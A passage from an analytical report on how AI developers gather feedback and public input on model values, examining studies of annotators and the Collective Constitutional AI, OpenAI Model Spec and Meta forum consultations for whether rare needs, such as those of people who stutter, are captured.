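Those percentages come from values that large parts of the population share. A model asked for answers with diverse values may produce a religious one and a secular one, but none that accounts for a caller who needs more time. To cover rare values, developers could write some answers themselves, based on concerns from interviews or earlier consultations. They could also let annotators write the answer they wanted, or at least explain their choice, as annotators did for 44% of comparisons in Community Alignment.

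### Changing who gives the feedback

Even if a pool includes many members of a group, the model may not match their judgements. Lai and colleagues studied this with four small language models and a dataset of offensive comments. They built a profile of each model from cases where its label matched none of the human labels, then ranked the annotators by how closely they resembled that profile. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the closest quarter.

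When Lai and colleagues built the profiles from three other datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the worst match, with 21% to 22% in the closest quarter, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the best, with 28% to 29%. The men were also the largest of the ten groups compared, with 169 people. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group is not enough to make models match its views, and they suspect that the text models first train on causes the mismatch.

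The evidence for this is weak. The researchers didn't train the models on these annotators' ratings, so the group's size could not have improved the match. With 169 people, chance alone could easily produce a figure three or four points below 25%. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the young African men were the worst match for only two of the four models, and a better match than average for one. The study gives developers a good reason to test models against each group separately, but it doesn't show whether recruiting more people from a group would help.

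Experiments that vary who gives the feedback are more informative. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of PRISM participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked that model. Groups of 100 picked well-liked models more reliably than groups of 10. In the American sample, the population as a whole liked the models picked by groups of 100 white people better than those picked by representative groups of 100, but non-white people liked them less. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

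No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. American participants rated the most popular model highest at most 45% of the time when it was one of the models they saw.

Ali and colleagues trained models on feedback from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on ratings by women did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on ratings by men. On emotional awareness, models trained on ratings by liberals scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on ratings by conservatives, and models trained on ratings by white participants scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on ratings by Black participants. Changing the annotators therefore changed the model, though the method of handling disagreement had a larger effect in this experiment. The scores depend on how the researchers measured toxicity and emotional awareness, so we can't tell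 from them whose feedback is better.

Groups this large are much easier to study than people with a rare experience. If 1% of the 1,095 participants stuttered, those 11 or so people, at five answers each, rated about 55 answers, too few to train a separate model. A developer who wants to know how feedback from people who stutter would change an AI receptionist would have to recruit them deliberately and show them conversations in which having time to speak matters.

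## Checking the public consultations AI developers have run

Annotators usually judge answers but have no say in the rules an AI model should follow. Some developers have also asked the public about the rules themselves.

### Who took part

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Under its 2023 method, an AI grader compared two responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle in the constitution, and Claude learned from these choices. Anthropic's staff had written the principles. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write their own principles and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

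OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held several community forums, which are deliberative polls where participants rate proposals before and after discussion.

| Exercise | People | Countries | Who could take part | Minimum detectable prevalence |
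|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | US | Adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI | 0.30% |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | A sample from each country | 0.19% overall, about 0.8% per country |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19, with a third of participants in the US | People who could read English | 0.30% overall, about 8% for an average country outside the US |
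| Meta forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 | US | A sample that deliberated in English | 0.93% |

The last column assumes random selection and an elicitation rate of 100%, meaning that every participant who holds the value gets it into the record. If only 30% do, the overall figure rises to 1% for the two exercises with about 1,000 people and to 3.1% for the 2025 forum.

It is also generous to assume that these consultations selected participants at random. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the participants for Collective Constitutional AI and balanced them on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools didn't allow the organisers to balance on race. The reports on OpenAI's survey and Meta's 2025 forum don't specify a sampling frame.

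Collective Constitutional AI had the strictest screening. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Without this screen, people in pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement, and even that would exclude 42% of adults.

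People who don't use AI may also want different things from it. About 60% of participants in Meta's 2023 forum had used ChatGPT. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious and much less willing to accept offensive chatbots. Discussion usually narrowed these gaps.

None of the reports on Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's survey or the 2025 forum describes giving a small group extra places. Anthropic says in *Collective Constitutional AI* that it considered snowball sampling starting from groups such as Black in AI, but decided that a representative sample was a manageable first step.

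### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Collective Constitutional AI ran on a modified version of Pol.is. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. The voting requirement reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also made writing a statement an optional task at the end. Participants wrote 1,127 statements.

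Suppose 1% of the participants, or about ten people, wanted an AI to give them time to finish a sentence. If each had a 30% chance of writing this down, there was a 97% chance that at least one of them did.

The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 statements. Its moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote some instead. According to Anthropic, they also removed requests that were technically infeasible or concerned product capabilities rather than values. That is reasonable, since a constitution can't give a model access to today's news, for example. But "The AI should wait until I have finished talking" could easily be taken for a feature request, and a moderator with only the sentence couldn't ask why the person wanted it, as an interviewer could. The organisers published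 their data, so auditors could check whether any of the 852 removed statements contained a value that appears nowhere else.

Next came the vote. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. Pol.is sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns, which had 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid participants. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was

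share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted a list of similar length because they knew their training method worked on the original. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. If both groups agree at the same rate, a statement needs agreement from about 85% of each group to reach that score.

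The percentages in this table are invented.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 1% who hold the value agree | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | Out |
| Most others agree, and the rest pass | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Out |
| Nearly everyone recognises the value | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | In |
| The larger group agrees, and most of the smaller one doesn't | 95% | 40% | 0.38 | Out |
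| Everyone agrees except a 1% minority with a lot to lose | 99% | 99% | 0.98 | In |

A value held by 1% or 2% of people fails the vote unless most others support it. Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing does, which puts unfamiliar values at a disadvantage. For example, fluent speakers may not object to giving people time to finish speaking, but if a fifth of each group passes because they aren't sure what the statement is about, it fails even if nobody disagrees.

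The holders' own votes hardly matter, because only one or two of the ten holders would have voted on any given statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 for each of the 275 statements. With so few votes, the scores were also imprecise. For a statement with 139 votes and 85% agreement in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.11. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements probably fell above or below the cut-off by chance.

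Three people then merged similar statements, and the organisers reworded the results as 75 principles. One participant had written that the AI "should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", and should stick with facts. The organisers merged this with a statement about proven facts, and the resulting principle favours facts over opinion but leaves out concern for all. Other principles cover kindness and respect, so this loss may not matter much, but if a merger dropped a rare value, the other principles might not cover it.

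One concern about a minority did become a principle. It draws on three statements about disabled people and favours the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's own constitution had no close match. A consensus vote can evidently protect a small group when most other people already see the need. But the principle doesn't mention giving people time to speak, and a voice assistant could be accessible in many other ways and still interrupt them.

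A principle also has to be relevant to some of the training prompts to have much effect on a model. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution, using the same prompts for both. It now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. For example, a principle about letting people finish would have little effect if no prompt involved someone who needed more time.

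The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and disability was one of the two with the biggest improvement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain this, but they didn't measure how closely the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this.

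### Reasons for a consensus rule, and its cost

Multiplying the two groups' shares prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. In the table's fourth example, about 76% of all participants agree, so the statement would win a majority vote, but it fails because most of the smaller group doesn't support it. Huang and colleagues also argue that people are less likely to reject a set of principles if every group broadly agrees with it.

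A consensus rule also limits the organisers' discretion and filters out odd requests. One participant proposed that "AI should be an ordained minister". To put rare views in the constitution, the organisers would have to accept all of them, including this one, or decide for themselves which to accept.

Contradictions are another problem. The list included one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organisers had written both as examples, and neither won enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. If both had, the model would have had to resolve the conflict itself, because the constitution didn't rank its principles.

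But the rule protects groups of about a third of participants. A 1% minority can't block a principle that would harm it, as the last row of the table shows. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". For someone proposing a rare value, it is stricter than majority rule, since 60% support in both groups would win an ordinary vote but scores only 0.36.

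The vote also left out a concern that Anthropic's staff had included. Four of the 58 principles in the company's own constitution are about how a response would seem to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. None of the public's 75 principles is, although one of the organisers' initial statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. The people with the most at stake couldn't vote because they lived outside the United States.

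Huang and colleagues mention that developers could instead keep every statement and let those with higher scores influence training more often. A statement with a score of 0.64 would then have nearly as much influence as one that just passed the cutoff. A value that only its holders support would still have almost no influence, so organisers would have to judge such values by what is at stake.

### Shared preferences in OpenAI's survey

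OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts, which it had chosen because people might disagree about the best response. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. They needed to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI designed three of the four responses to reflect different realistic opinions, which reduces the problem of annotators seeing only similar answers.

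Participants could raise a value only if a prompt gave them a reason to mention it. If a value is relevant to one prompt in a hundred, 1,000 participants would have made between 50 and 200 relevant judgements. Even if a different person made each one, the minimum detectable prevalence would rise from 0.30% to between 1.5% and 5.8%.

OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. If 1% of participants had disagreed with every ranking, they would have lowered this average by less than one percentage point.

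The company then looked for changes to the Spec that would close the largest gaps. In an automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. This works against rare values, because a change that satisfies 10 people out of 1,000 may reduce agreement with the other 990. In another version, a researcher read the feedback and wrote proposals. The researcher recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed.

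OpenAI says this work focused on preferences shared across the crowd and that it hopes to study disagreement later. Staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, but didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI published the responses, so auditors can search participants' written explanations and criteria for concerns that only one or two people raised.

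Shared defaults are easier to defend if people can change them. OpenAI argues that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and it invests in personalisation. Someone who stutters could tell a voice assistant to wait longer, which may work better than making it wait longer for everybody. But users have to know they can ask, and personal settings don't help people affected by someone else's AI, such as passers-by recorded by a stranger's AI glasses.

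### Fixed proposals at Meta's forums

Meta's forum in November 2025 was about AI glasses. Participants rated proposals that the organisers had written in advance. After the discussions, 72.7% opposed glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture, while 16.0% were in favour (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

In the small groups, however, participants saw a good reason for an exception. Always-on glasses could help disabled people interpret their surroundings, for example by turning text into audio, without needing their permission each time. No proposal covered this, so nobody could vote for it, and it appears only in the report's description of the discussions. A designer who looked only at the ratings would probably conclude that the glasses should never run without asking permission each time.

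The forum also included too few members of some groups to say much about them. About 14 participants (4.3%) hadn't finished high school, so the minimum detectable prevalence within that group is 19%. The report lists no non-binary participants. If 1% of American adults are non-binary, a random sample of 319 would have only a 4% chance of including none.

Software moderated the video discussions, managing the queue of speakers and nudging quiet people to talk. More than 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, though 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Someone who stutters might welcome a guaranteed turn and find a nudge stressful, but either reaction would barely affect the results of a survey of all 319 people.

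Earlier forums covered more countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the 2023 forum, which was about chatbots. The 2024 forum took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), participants discussed how AI agents should interact with users and offer them personalised help.

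Meta says its teams use the findings to inform product and policy decisions. To trace a value from the findings into those decisions, auditors would need to know which decisions changed and which findings led to the changes.

### Repeating a consultation around the world

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of consultations about AI with people in many countries. If a round had 1,000 participants, allocated in proportion to each country's population, a country with 1% of the world's people would have ten. The minimum detectable prevalence would be 0.30% for the world but 26% for that country.

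Repeating the consultation can help if the organisers recruit new people each time. Five rounds of 1,000 would lower the worldwide figure to 0.06%, but only for values that people could express in every round. If each round covers a different subject, people with a rare concern about voice assistants may be able to raise it in only one round. Organisers could avoid this by ending every round with the same open question about what else matters to people.

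### Public input into the current rules

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. In its announcement, it doesn't mention a public consultation or say whether the public's principles from 2023 had any influence. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) notes that the document names 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

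Fifteen well-chosen experts can contribute a great deal, including concerns they have heard from patients, clients or parishioners, but they can't replace a search for uncommon experiences. Even a random sample of 15 people would have a minimum detectable prevalence of 18%. For future versions, Anthropic expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other disciplines.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it has made many changes to the spec in response to feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The company doesn't say how many changes came from the public, or how many people asked for each one.

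In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did this because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It doesn't present the five values as the result of a consultation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct its models.

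Values this broad can cover a rare concern even if nobody raised it. Under the new Spec, care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and a model that did this well would let a caller who stutters finish speaking. But we can't tell from the wording whether OpenAI had heard of such callers being interrupted, or whether it tests for this. Auditors could find out more by playing recordings of people who stutter to a voice model and counting how often it interrupts them.
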